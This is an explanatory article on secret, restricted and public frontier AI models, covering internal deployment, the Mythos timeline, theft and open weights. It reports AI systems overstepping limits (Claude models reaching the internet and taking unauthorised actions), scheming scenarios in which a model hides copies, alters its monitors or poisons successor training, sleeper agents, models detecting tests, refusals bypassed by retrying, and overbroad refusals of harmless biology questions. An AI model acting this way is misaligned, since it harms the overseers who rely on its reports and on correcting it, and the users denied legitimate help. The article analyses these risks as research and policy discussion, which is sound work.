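# Public and secret frontier AI models, and the risk that a government or an individual releases a dangerous system

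## What makes a frontier model public, restricted or secret?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build them, and staff normally use a new model before anyone outside the company can. During that period the public may know a good deal about the model or may not know that it exists. Some frontier models never leave the company. People disagree about whether a dangerous model is a greater threat while it is hidden or once it is public, and about who might knowingly release one.

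The core of a frontier model is its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Most users never have a copy of them. They send requests over the internet to the developer's computers, which run the model and return answers, so the developer can refuse a request, record it or close the user's account. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on rented computers without the developer's permission and remove its safeguards, which are the training and filters that make it decline dangerous requests.

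Many frontier models now also work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. A chatbot can explain what a software flaw is, but an agent can also search a program for one, write code to exploit it and run the code. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. People can misuse such a skill. A model can also do harm through misalignment, which means pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

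### From internal use to open weights

The earliest stage is internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The paper, most of whose authors work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that the internal version of a system may have different safeguards and wider permissions than the version customers get. Staff can also use the system for AI research, which gives a company a reason to use a strong model long before selling it, or instead of selling it. A developer can limit access further, to a single team. If the company tells nobody outside, the deployment is hidden internal use.

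A company can also disclose that a model exists without releasing it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed two unreleased models, Model 1 and Model 2, in a risk report. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company did not intend to release Model 2, and SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic used it heavily. *Anthropic Risk Report*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes the company's description of Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", the strongest model that Anthropic's outside partners had in June. Stix and colleagues had predicted a year earlier that a growing number of advanced systems would run only within the organizations that developed them, possibly for as long as they were in use, and as of August Model 2 was on course to be one of these systems.

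A restricted model is available only to a chosen group of outside partners or agencies. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave Mythos Preview to companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, for cybersecurity work only. On 2 June the company announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would add about 150 organisations to the original group of roughly 50. In October it opened a wider scheme for security professionals, with three tiers of access. Restricted access can therefore extend to anything from a dozen firms to a large vetted profession.

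With a public service, anyone who signs up can use the model, while the weights stay on computers that the developer controls. The developer can still add a filter later or withdraw the model. It can do neither for copies of published weights, because nobody can recall them. So far, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones.

Developers sometimes skip steps or take them out of order. Model 2 may never go beyond internal use, and outside customers were testing Mythos Preview before the public had heard of it.

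### What a developer can keep secret

Calling a model secret can mean that its developer is hiding its existence, its capabilities, what people use it for, or its weights. The developer can disclose any of the first three while withholding the others.

The existence of Mythos was a secret until 26 March 2026. That evening, Fortune published *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), which reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search, including a draft blog post announcing the model. The company blamed human error, confirmed that it was developing the model, and said that early-access customers were already trying it. Those customers therefore knew about the model before the public did, and presumably before some competitors.

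OpenAI took a different course in the summer of 2025. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Acharya and Delaney describe a model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad but that OpenAI would not release for months. Outsiders knew about the model and its most striking skill but could not use it.

It is harder for an outsider to learn how a model is used than what it can do, because test scores don't show what people decide to do with it. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, gives examples of possible uses. (He uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.) The armed forces might want such a system's help to win the next war. A company's lawyers might want its help with lawsuits, and its security team might want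 help identifying employees who leak information. Even an open developer reveals little about such uses. When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it mentioned continuing talks with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, but disclosed almost nothing about any use that resulted.

A developer can keep a model's weights secret and still tell the public about the rest of the model. Kokotajlo proposes roughly this as a compromise. He says that the public should know what the latest systems can do, scientists should be able to study them and criticise the case for their safety, and terrorists should not get the weights. Anthropic did part of this with Mythos Preview. It published a system card of more than 200 pages on the model's abilities and failings, but gave only partners and testers access to the model.

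Guarded weights can still be stolen. In its *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. It added that it did not think such states were making this a priority.

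### What "releasing a dangerous system" can mean

The phrase has three senses, and an argument about one may not carry over to the others.

Public release gives people access to a model through a service or its published weights. The danger then depends on what a very large number of strangers choose to do with it and how well its safeguards work.

Operational use means setting a system to act on other people's networks, property or territory. This can happen without the public having access to the system or knowing about it. An agency that directed an AI agent to break into a foreign power grid would have released a dangerous system in this sense, even if it kept the system's existence, abilities and weights secret.

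A system escapes when, without its holder deciding to release it, it acts outside the limits set for it or its weights leave the holder's control. This can happen without the system breaking out of anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models reached the internet because somebody had misconfigured a test environment, and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took actions there that nobody had authorised.

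One event may also fall under two of these headings. If an employee copies the weights and posts them online, the event is both an escape from the company and a public release.

A company is more likely to release a model publicly, because it earns money by selling access and has few lawful reasons to attack anyone's network. A government mostly has the opposite incentives. It has adversaries and agencies whose job is to act against them, and it would lose much of its advantage by giving everyone the same tool. These are only tendencies, since a state might publish weights to weaken a rival's industry, and a company might supply the model and engineers for a government's operation. Still, a government that "releases" a dangerous model is more likely to use it in an operation, which might never become public, than to offer it for download.

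### Claude Mythos, February to June 2026

Anthropic's own documents make Mythos an unusually well-dated example. During training, the company saw signs that the model would be very capable. For the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Staff got an early version on 24 February, according to the Mythos Preview system card. The later dates come from the announcements and Fortune's report, and the last column is calculated from the dates.

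| Date (2026) | Event | Days since first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | An early version goes into internal use | 0 |
| 26 March | A leak leads Anthropic to confirm the model | 30 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the restricted release and publishes the system card | 42 |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations to the restricted group | 98 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 becomes a public service; partners get Mythos 5 | 105 |

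When Anthropic announced the restricted release on 7 April, it said many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. It also said that it had chosen to withhold the model from general use, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it sets for itself, did not require this. Different management could therefore have decided to sell the model to the public under the same policy.

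Fable 5 and Mythos 5, launched in June, are the same model, newer than Mythos Preview, with the same weights but different safeguards. According to Anthropic's launch post, separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests to Fable 5, the public version. If a request touches on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's skills into a competing one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 is the version for approved partners, with some of these restrictions lifted. Anthropic has kept this pairing in later versions, up to the one on its page *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

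The 105 days are therefore the time it took for part of a class of capability to reach the public, rather than the delay in releasing a single model. On 9 June the public got Mythos-level help with programming and research, but Mythos-level hacking, the skill that had led Anthropic to hold the model back, remained available only to the partners. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, and Mythos 5 performs far better than both.

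Other people count differently. The AI Futures Project's essay *Beware delaying public deployment*, written about four months after the first internal use, treats Mythos as still unreleased, which is correct for Mythos Preview itself. (In June, a US government order had led Anthropic to suspend both new models for a time.) A figure for "the gap" means little unless its author specifies the model, the skill and the kind of access.

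### How large is the internal-public gap?

The internal-public gap is the difference, in time or capability, between the best model in internal use and the best one the public can use. Few numerical estimates of it exist. In 2025, Kokotajlo offered a guess, without data, that three to nine months typically pass between when a frontier capability first exists and when it is announced to the public.

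He measures from when a capability first exists to when it is announced, so the Mythos figure to compare is 42 days, not 105. That is less than half his lower bound, but it does not show he was mistaken, because the 42 days start later than his measure does. They start on 24 February, when staff at large could begin to use the model, and training had produced the capability before then. For Mythos to fit the bottom of his range, the capability would have to have existed by 7 January, about seven weeks earlier. This is possible, and Anthropic's remark about early signs during training is compatible with it, but the remark is undated. If the forced confirmation of 26 March counts as the announcement, the capability would have to date from late December. The 42 days are best read as a minimum, and they come from one model at one company that chose to publish the date.

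The time to announcement, which is Kokotajlo's measure, can mislead. OpenAI announced its mathematics model months before providing any access, so the gap was short on that measure but long for anyone who wanted to use or test the model.

Outsiders cannot see when a capability first appeared in training, what staff have used a model for, or how many unannounced models exist. Omitting unannounced models distorts any average gap in time, since the longest gaps belong to models the public has not heard of, including any inside government agencies. The International AI Safety Report states, in a passage that Stix and colleagues quote, that "Very little is publicly known about internal deployments." Even when a developer is forthcoming, its own account is usually the only source. Nobody can calculate a gap in time for Model 2 while it has no release date, and the only public information about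 the difference in capability is Anthropic's word "somewhat".

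## Why might secrecy make a dangerous model more dangerous?

A model can do harm before the public has it, which makes the gap between internal and public models matter more. Many companies' safety policies concentrated on tests just before public release, almost as if a model could do no harm until then. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, objected to this in January 2025. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* warns that a thief can take the model, an employee can misuse it, and the model can act on unintended goals while staff are using it or even during training. A test just before release comes too late for any of these, although METR still wanted such tests because they can stop outsiders from misusing a public service. The first real incidents of AI systems escaping human control have since come from models in internal use, according to *Handoff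 at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026).

METR also criticised companies that develop a model in secret and announce it only on release, because doing so exposes people to risk without their knowledge or consent. Other writers argue that secrecy also makes harm more likely.

### Few people check the model

Kokotajlo's essay for the AI Futures Project predicts that a company that builds AGI will keep it secret for some months, because its leaders will fear a public backlash, stronger competition and officials who might shut the project down. Only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff would know what the latest systems could do. A few dozen people would work on making those systems trustworthy and checking whether they were. A similarly small group of company leaders and some officials from the US executive branch would read the reports and decide which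 warnings to take seriously and which fixes were not worth making.

Kokotajlo compares the arguments he expects inside an AGI project with one in the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. Some physicists worried that the first test would ignite the atmosphere, and after calculation and argument they concluded that it was safe. Kokotajlo expects the arguments about AGI to be equally grave but to involve fewer calculations and more speculation, because nobody has laws that predict what goals a model will acquire in training. Some failures would leave the model open to correction, but others would lead it to hide the failure. If the model were more capable than its overseers and had wide permissions, one hidden failure could be catastrophic. He thinks the most likely outcome is a misaligned system that the people in charge believe to be safe.

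Kokotajlo used to think openness was the greater danger. He believed it would set off a race that somebody would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AGI to seize power, so the best hope was for well-meaning people to build AGI first. He changed his mind partly because he decided the race was happening anyway. Rivals were already going about as fast as they could, and the Chinese government would find out about an American AGI whether or not the American public did. He also came to think he had underrated the danger of concentrated power, which would tempt even well-meaning people. He says he isn't confident in the argument and is even less confident in any particular policy.

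Some commenters on an online forum questioned the claim about rivals in the AI Futures Project's essay. One wrote that American companies do not spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so published results and outside access could show domestic competitors which line of research to follow and help them raise money. Another replied that the main question was whether a company with a longer lead would do more safety work. Neither offered evidence on that question. The case for secrecy depends heavily on the answer, because a longer lead does not protect anyone if the company uses it to go faster.

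The prediction about checkers has partly come true. Outside testers see private models only when a company agrees, and according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), they get short testing windows and limited access. One person told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with a company. Inside the companies, people read very little of what agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and staff read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from this that people review about one transcript in a million, or fewer. OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its agents' coding sessions were sent for review. Oversight therefore depends heavily on the monitors, which are also AI systems. These small fractions don't prove that it is weak, because the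 monitors are supposed to pick out the most suspicious cases.

A company can announce a model, as Anthropic did with Model 2, and still cause this problem by leaving nearly all the checking to its own staff. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore as much about outsiders' access to a model as about whether its existence is secret.

### A flawed model can help to build the next one

Stix and colleagues imagine a company that puts a new model to work on AI research. The model does well at first, perhaps cutting the cost of training to a third, and its developers give it more resources and more freedom. Then it meets obstacles such as lengthy ethics reviews, legal questions and people who want to change its objective. Getting around them helps it finish its task, which reinforces the behavior, and eventually the model routinely seeks resources and avoids oversight. Stix and colleagues call this scheming,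 meaning pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically. A scheming model with access to the company's systems could hide copies of itself, alter the software that monitors it or sabotage research meant to detect scheming.

The model could also influence its successor, according to Pistillo and colleagues. It could tamper with the data the successor learns from, or with the separate models that score the successor's answers during training. It could then sabotage the tests that would have exposed the tampering. The successor would inherit the flaw, be more capable and help train another model. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle".

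The paper presents the cycle as a possibility and labels its diagram illustrative, but some parts of the cycle have been observed. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish a company's ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. This result is also a problem for advocates of openness, because if the standard tests can't find the flaw, having more outsiders run them won't reveal it. Outside access would help only if it brought in people with better methods or more time.

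A company can use a model to help build its successor while also selling it to the public, so this cycle doesn't require secrecy. But users and independent researchers may notice odd behaviour in a public model before it has done much work on its successor. If the model is secret, the successor may already be in use by the time anyone outside sees either model.

### Does the danger depend on fully automated research?

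Stix and colleagues write of a system that would "partially or fully" automate AI research, and Pistillo and colleagues say explicitly that the danger does not require AI systems to build their successors without human help. That claim is persuasive for flaws that one model passes to the next. To pass on a flaw, a model needs a consistent misaligned goal, some control over the next model's data, code or tests, and reviewers who miss what it does. All of these conditions can hold while people still choose the experiments. Full automation would make the model's actions more likely to go unnoticed, because it would remove the reviewers.

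Automation matters more for speed. Stix and colleagues illustrate this with algorithmic efficiency, a measure of how little computing power a model needs for a given performance. On the estimate they use, efficiency improves threefold each year, so a developer can match this year's result next year with a third of the computing power. If help from AI raised the yearly factor from 3 to 9, the improvement after *t* years would be 9^*t*. This equals 3, the old yearly improvement, when *t* is one half, so a year's progress would take six months. The pace would therefore double, because two threefold improvements would fit into a year, although Stix and colleagues describe the change as tripling the rate of progress. If each new model then sped up research further, the pace would keep rising.

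Anthropic's pace of progress may already have roughly doubled. Pistillo and colleagues report METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI systems in internal use were probably contributing. The estimate measures a different quantity from the calculation above, and it doesn't attribute the whole increase to AI.

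Most other figures on automation come from the companies themselves. Pistillo and colleagues collected these:

| Company | What the company reported about itself in 2026 | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of newly merged code written by Claude (November) | More than 90% |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" (August) | 26%, up from under 1% in February |
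| Anthropic | Agents doing research and engineering at any one time (August) | About 30,000 |
| OpenAI | Workdays of agent effort per human workday in its research organisation (November) | 5.7 |

The companies chose their own measures, so the table cannot show which is further ahead. AI can also write a large share of the code while people supervise it closely. Anthropic puts more than 90% of the work at or above a level it calls "AI collaborates", where agents do large pieces under close human direction and people still make the decisions. According to Pistillo and colleagues, companies have handed over decision-making the least, and people still set the broad direction of research and approve steps such as releasing a model.

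The companies have a strong reason to give agents more of the work. Anthropic reported that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, and once agents do most of the work, people become the main delay. Frontier companies expect agents to be able to develop their successors without people in the loop between 2027 and 2028. The figures suggest that agents already have enough influence over training to pass on a flaw. The flaw would be hardest to catch if agents sustained the whole process without people, but that does not seem to have happened yet.

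### Power can grow out of sight

A model that does exactly what its users want can also be dangerous if few people have access to it. In another scenario from Stix and colleagues, an executive and a small number of trusted researchers gain unrestricted access to their company's next model. They use it to write persuasive messages, find people's psychological weaknesses and plan complicated schemes. Corporate wrongdoing normally requires employees, who leave records, and a coup requires many conspirators, any of whom might refuse. AI agents could replace most of these people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that government officials might also gain exclusive access to models with skills such as weapons design and hacking.

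Kokotajlo thinks milder abuses would tempt people with no such ambitions. Leaders who had made reckless decisions during the project might fear being tried if they gave up control, and ask their AI systems how to avoid that.

Outsiders might see few signs that a company is secretly developing much stronger AI. Until now, such progress has usually required more chips and electricity, which are hard to hide, but Stix and colleagues point out that progress from better software would not require that extra hardware and power. An employee who could edit an internal model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each request, could also tell the model always to serve that employee's interests. Stix and colleagues cite a small precedent at Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, whose public model Grok 3 was at one point reportedly instructed to ignore sources that mentioned Musk or Donald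 Trump spreading misinformation. An engineer at the company seemingly confirmed this. Such an instruction could last much longer in a model that only a handful of people use.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's essay doubted that publicity would prevent a concentration of power. The reader argued that whoever chooses a superhuman system's goals holds the power, whether or not the public knows, and that telling the US president might merely move that power from a company to the White House. Kokotajlo makes a weaker claim than this objection assumes. He accepts that the same small group would still make the decisions, but expects disclosure to bring more people into the debate and make a secret bid for power less likely.

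The coup scenario also needs a much more capable system than the misalignment cycle. Anthropic's agents can write most of the company's code and still be unable to replace the soldiers and officials a coup requires. Stix and colleagues call the scenario hypothetical, and its plausibility depends on abilities that nobody has yet shown in public.

### The public cannot prepare for what it has not seen

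People can adjust to a dangerous ability if they know about it. METR gives the example of image generators without safeguards, which can produce photorealistic pictures of almost anything. Someone who doesn't know this may believe a shocking photograph that they would otherwise treat with suspicion. Governments also need warning so they can adjust, and they usually get it from public products.

According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), when a public model goes wrong, outside scrutiny often leads the company to improve it. Internal use doesn't draw that scrutiny, and most legal duties begin only when a company releases a system. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds that policymakers and the public are poorly equipped to measure the risks of internal use.

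Another reader of the AI Futures Project's essay questioned how much there was to hide, since progress in AI is fairly predictable and everyone knows what the next improvements will be: longer tasks, better memory and fewer made-up answers. A company several months ahead is presumably ahead on those. The objection holds while progress stays steady. Stix and colleagues agree that outsiders could predict progress fairly well over the past decade, but they expect automated research to break the trend. If the pace doubles inside a company and its releases don't keep up, forecasts based on public models will fall further behind each month.

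*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and that staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The sources were anonymous and gave no measurements that an outsider could check, so their account is evidence of a large gap between the public and unreleased models but doesn't establish its size.

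A delay before release can also help the public. Acharya and Delaney call this delay a possible "adaptation buffer", in which security firms could use a new model to find and fix software flaws before criminals had anything comparable. Project Glasswing did roughly this. But the firms had to know about the model and have access to it, so when a model is wholly secret, only its owner benefits from the extra time.

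### Theft and sabotage

A rival state has good reasons to steal a frontier model while it is still secret. Acharya and Delaney estimated in 2025 that training one costs close to $1 billion, and US export controls aim to keep the necessary chips from America's adversaries. A thief who waited for public release would be months behind, so the most valuable model to steal is one still in internal use, especially if it can do AI research.

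RAND, an American research institute, has defined five levels of security for AI companies. The lowest keeps out hobbyists, and the highest should withstand the world's most capable attackers. Google described Gemini 2.5, a model from 2025, as aligned with level two. Some components of the top level did not yet exist, according to *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, so no company could simply buy it. In a summary of their longer report, *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney judged the industry's defences probably insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

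Several breaches support that judgement. In 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. As Acharya and Delaney describe them, these breaches involved information and access, so they are evidence of weak security but not of stolen weights.

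A saboteur would corrupt the model without taking it. Researchers showed in 2023 that as few as 100 poisoned examples in a training set could manipulate a model's output. In 2024 others built "sleeper agents", models that passed safety tests but misbehaved when a particular trigger appeared. If such a model helped train later ones, the damage could spread to them just as an accidental flaw would.

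It is less clear that secrecy makes theft more likely. Thieves can also steal the weights behind a public service, and METR concedes that hiding a model's existence or abilities provides some protection. This should work best against casual criminals, who are unlikely to search for something they have never heard of, but intelligence services have reason to watch the leading companies whatever they announce. METR adds that a company can end the risk from customers by closing a service, while the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist and security is weak.

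Secrecy can also weaken the pressure to secure a model. Strong security is expensive and slows research, and outsiders can't demand it for a model they don't know about. But strict security can leave fewer people to check the model, because limiting access to stop spies also keeps out colleagues who might have noticed a fault. Kokotajlo's compromise between openness and guarded weights would ease this conflict.

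### Could a secret project stay secret?

The leaders of the Manhattan Project hid it from Congress, partly because they feared Congress would cut off its funding. But Soviet spies obtained information about the bomb's design, and Stalin knew more about the project than Congress did. Kokotajlo expects an AGI project to repeat this pattern, with the Chinese government informed and the American public unaware. Secrecy would then do little to hold back China, but it would still shield the project from domestic oversight.

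*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Still, companies may not want to hide their best models. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view on whether companies would release a model that could meaningfully speed up AI research, ten expected them to keep it internal, four expected a public release and six thought it would depend on the circumstances.

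Interviewees who expected companies to hold back their models cited competitors and scarce computing power, which a company can use for its own research or for customers. The most common argument that companies would release them was that they need money. A startup founder said that the companies need to raise another $20 billion every year, and that investors want to see revenue grow. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and earlier participants had recommended some of them, so the interviews are a better guide to the arguments than to how many researchers hold each view.

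People disagree most strongly about a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would build better AI systems at an accelerating pace without outsiders noticing. Some critics expect diminishing returns instead. Among the people Field and colleagues interviewed, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. Other critics think an explosion could not be kept secret, because employees talk, investors ask questions, and satellites can photograph a large data centre. Kokotajlo himself accepts that concealment might fail if training required constant contact with millions of customers.

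People who take the possibility seriously have answers to most of these objections. Agents could do the work of many employees who might otherwise talk, and a company can record everything an agent does and erase its memory. The company could earn money by selling weaker models, as one researcher in the interviews predicted. From the outside, a data centre full of research agents looks much like one that serves customers, and the secret might need to last only a few months. These answers make a secret explosion conceivable but not likely, especially while companies still employ many people who know what the newest models can do.

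Mills' two dozen sources show that those people were still talking in 2026. Suppliers are another weak point. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* includes a guess that researchers at a frontier company use a very long list of outside software, much of it maintained by independent developers, and a spy could try to get in through any of it. Companies also reveal secrets by boasting. Mills reported that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unsolved for more than 150 years.

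A leak may still change little. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's essay, one participant thought that people in the industry and investors would basically know what was happening, but that everyone else could dismiss reports without credible sources as hype. An employee who wanted to convince the public that a hidden model was dangerous would need test results or records of what it had done, and a company with good security would guard those. Government involvement could make speaking out even harder. Kokotajlo suggests that a president whom the company had already let in on the secret would be inclined to treat a whistleblower as a traitor.

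## When is a public model the greater danger?

The main argument for withholding a dangerous model is that releasing it gives more people access, and some of them will misuse it or build on it recklessly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out much of this argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), when the leading companies still published a lot of their research. He used "openness" mainly to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas promptly. If every developer had the same algorithms, they would differ in little except computing power and data, and more of them would be near the lead when someone came close to building superintelligent AI.

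Bostrom's main concern is that a close race leaves nobody time to be careful. Suppose a working system needs another six months of development before people can control it. A developer with a long lead can take that time, but a less careful rival may overtake one with a short lead. The same risk arises if the safe version of a system runs much more slowly than the unsafe one. Bostrom expects a large enough group of competitors to include at least one team willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

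He also considers technologies that make attack much cheaper than defence. His example is an engineered microorganism that costs little to make, could devastate the natural environment and is prohibitively expensive to protect against. If many independent groups could make it, he thinks one would eventually release it by accident, in a war, as blackmail or out of a desire to destroy the world.

The number of people with access to a model strongly affects the risk. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were one in 100,000, a value invented for illustration, that chance would be about 0.05% with 50 people, about 10% with 10,000, and over 99.99% with a million. Real users differ from one another, and safeguards should make *p* much smaller for a public service than for open weights. Withholding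 a model helps only if the people who keep it are trustworthy. Five holders who each had a one-in-ten chance of using it disastrously would produce a 41% chance of catastrophe, far higher than the 10,000 ordinary users would.

Bostrom thinks developers should share safety techniques and be open about their goals, and he sees both benefits and costs in openness about capabilities. Outsiders may be especially useful on safety, because developers can more easily fool themselves about how safe a system is than about how well it works. He also accepts that openness makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits of AI for itself. He is less persuaded that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check, since systems built from the same published code might all have the same flaw.

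### What outsiders can copy and keep

A public service reveals much less than published code, but rivals can still learn from it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, without needing the stronger model's weights. Rivals can also use a public model as a research assistant. Anthropic has tried to prevent both. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company put countermeasures in Fable 5 against machine-learning work that could plausibly help train a frontier model.

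Open weights are a harder problem. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), publishing a model with dangerous abilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals just by trying again a few times.

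CFG's *Beyond the binary* (2025) cites research showing that well-meaning users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident when they adapt it to a new task, and that standard tests often miss the change. The report also points out that one company's caution does not bind another. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its model Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. That year DeepSeek published the weights of an updated version of its R1 model, which scored higher than Claude Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure skill with weapons, so the comparison doesn't show that R1 was equally dangerous. CFG proposes that developers widen access to a model in stages, starting each stage only when there is evidence that the previous one was safe enough.

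Open weights also have advantages. AISI lists private hosting, lower costs, independence from a supplier that might change or withdraw the model, and safety research that requires the weights. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, in an older debate described by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argued that proprietary systems controlling what everyone reads were a greater short-term danger than any "imagined catastrophe" from open ones. Defenders can also use open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used one called GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach by OpenAI's agents. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replied that criminals who hold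 data to ransom can change tactics within a week, which a hospital cannot do.

### How much help can a model give an attacker?

The best public evidence comes from cybersecurity. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports tests of the model on separate hacking puzzles and on a longer attack. The model solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The longer test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The attacker starts with a foothold and must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

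Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulated network, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment, Mythos Preview got stuck on the office computers, so the test revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that about a month later a newer version finished the first network in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten.

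These networks were easier targets than many real ones because no staff or software actively defended them and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but was unsure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. That is still a serious concern for public release, because attackers can choose their targets and many organisations have weak defences. Attempts are also cheap. AISI estimated that one full run on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

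An open-weight model has since produced working attacks on real software. *Open-weight models* (2026), a page by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, summarises an October test involving the web browser Firefox. Firefox's developers had published security fixes that users had not yet received, and such fixes can show an attacker where the flaws are. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, turned fixes for six releases of the browser into attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each.

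Biological attacks could be worse, but the evidence is weaker. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company sets itself two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It treats the model as having reached the first, which is the ability to help with known weapons. It judged that the model had not reached the second, which concerns new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the quoted statement concerns a version that ordinary customers do not get.

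Evidence from beginners is less alarming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices did practical laboratory work with or without help from AI models. The trial found no significant difference between the groups on the main outcome. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew which participants had used AI, which made it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards. Earlier studies of hands-on work were rare, and they were short or had ten participants or fewer.

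The result is a useful correction to written tests, which may overstate how much models help novices. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that models outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended chemistry and biology questions, writing laboratory procedures and solving problems that arise in the lab. Novices may still fail to ask the right question or lack the manual skill to follow good advice. But a trial of 153 people can miss a modest effect, and models have advanced a good deal since the mid-2025 versions it used. The trial therefore does not establish that novices would gain nothing from a 2026 model.

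Anthropic's statement is about well-resourced groups and the trial is about beginners, so they don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that, so far, the biological case for withholding a model rests more on the danger from people who already have money, laboratories and some expertise than on the danger from beginners. There are fewer such people, but they are also better able to steal a withheld model.

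A developer can release a model while restricting some of its capabilities, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. According to the announcement quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, the model's cyber skills could cause serious damage without safeguards. The restrictions also block harmless work. thezvi complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to a weaker model. Such restrictions are much less dependable for models with open weights.

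### How much time does withholding buy?

Withholding a model protects the public only until someone else releases one with the same skill. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is therefore a rough guide to how long the protection lasts.

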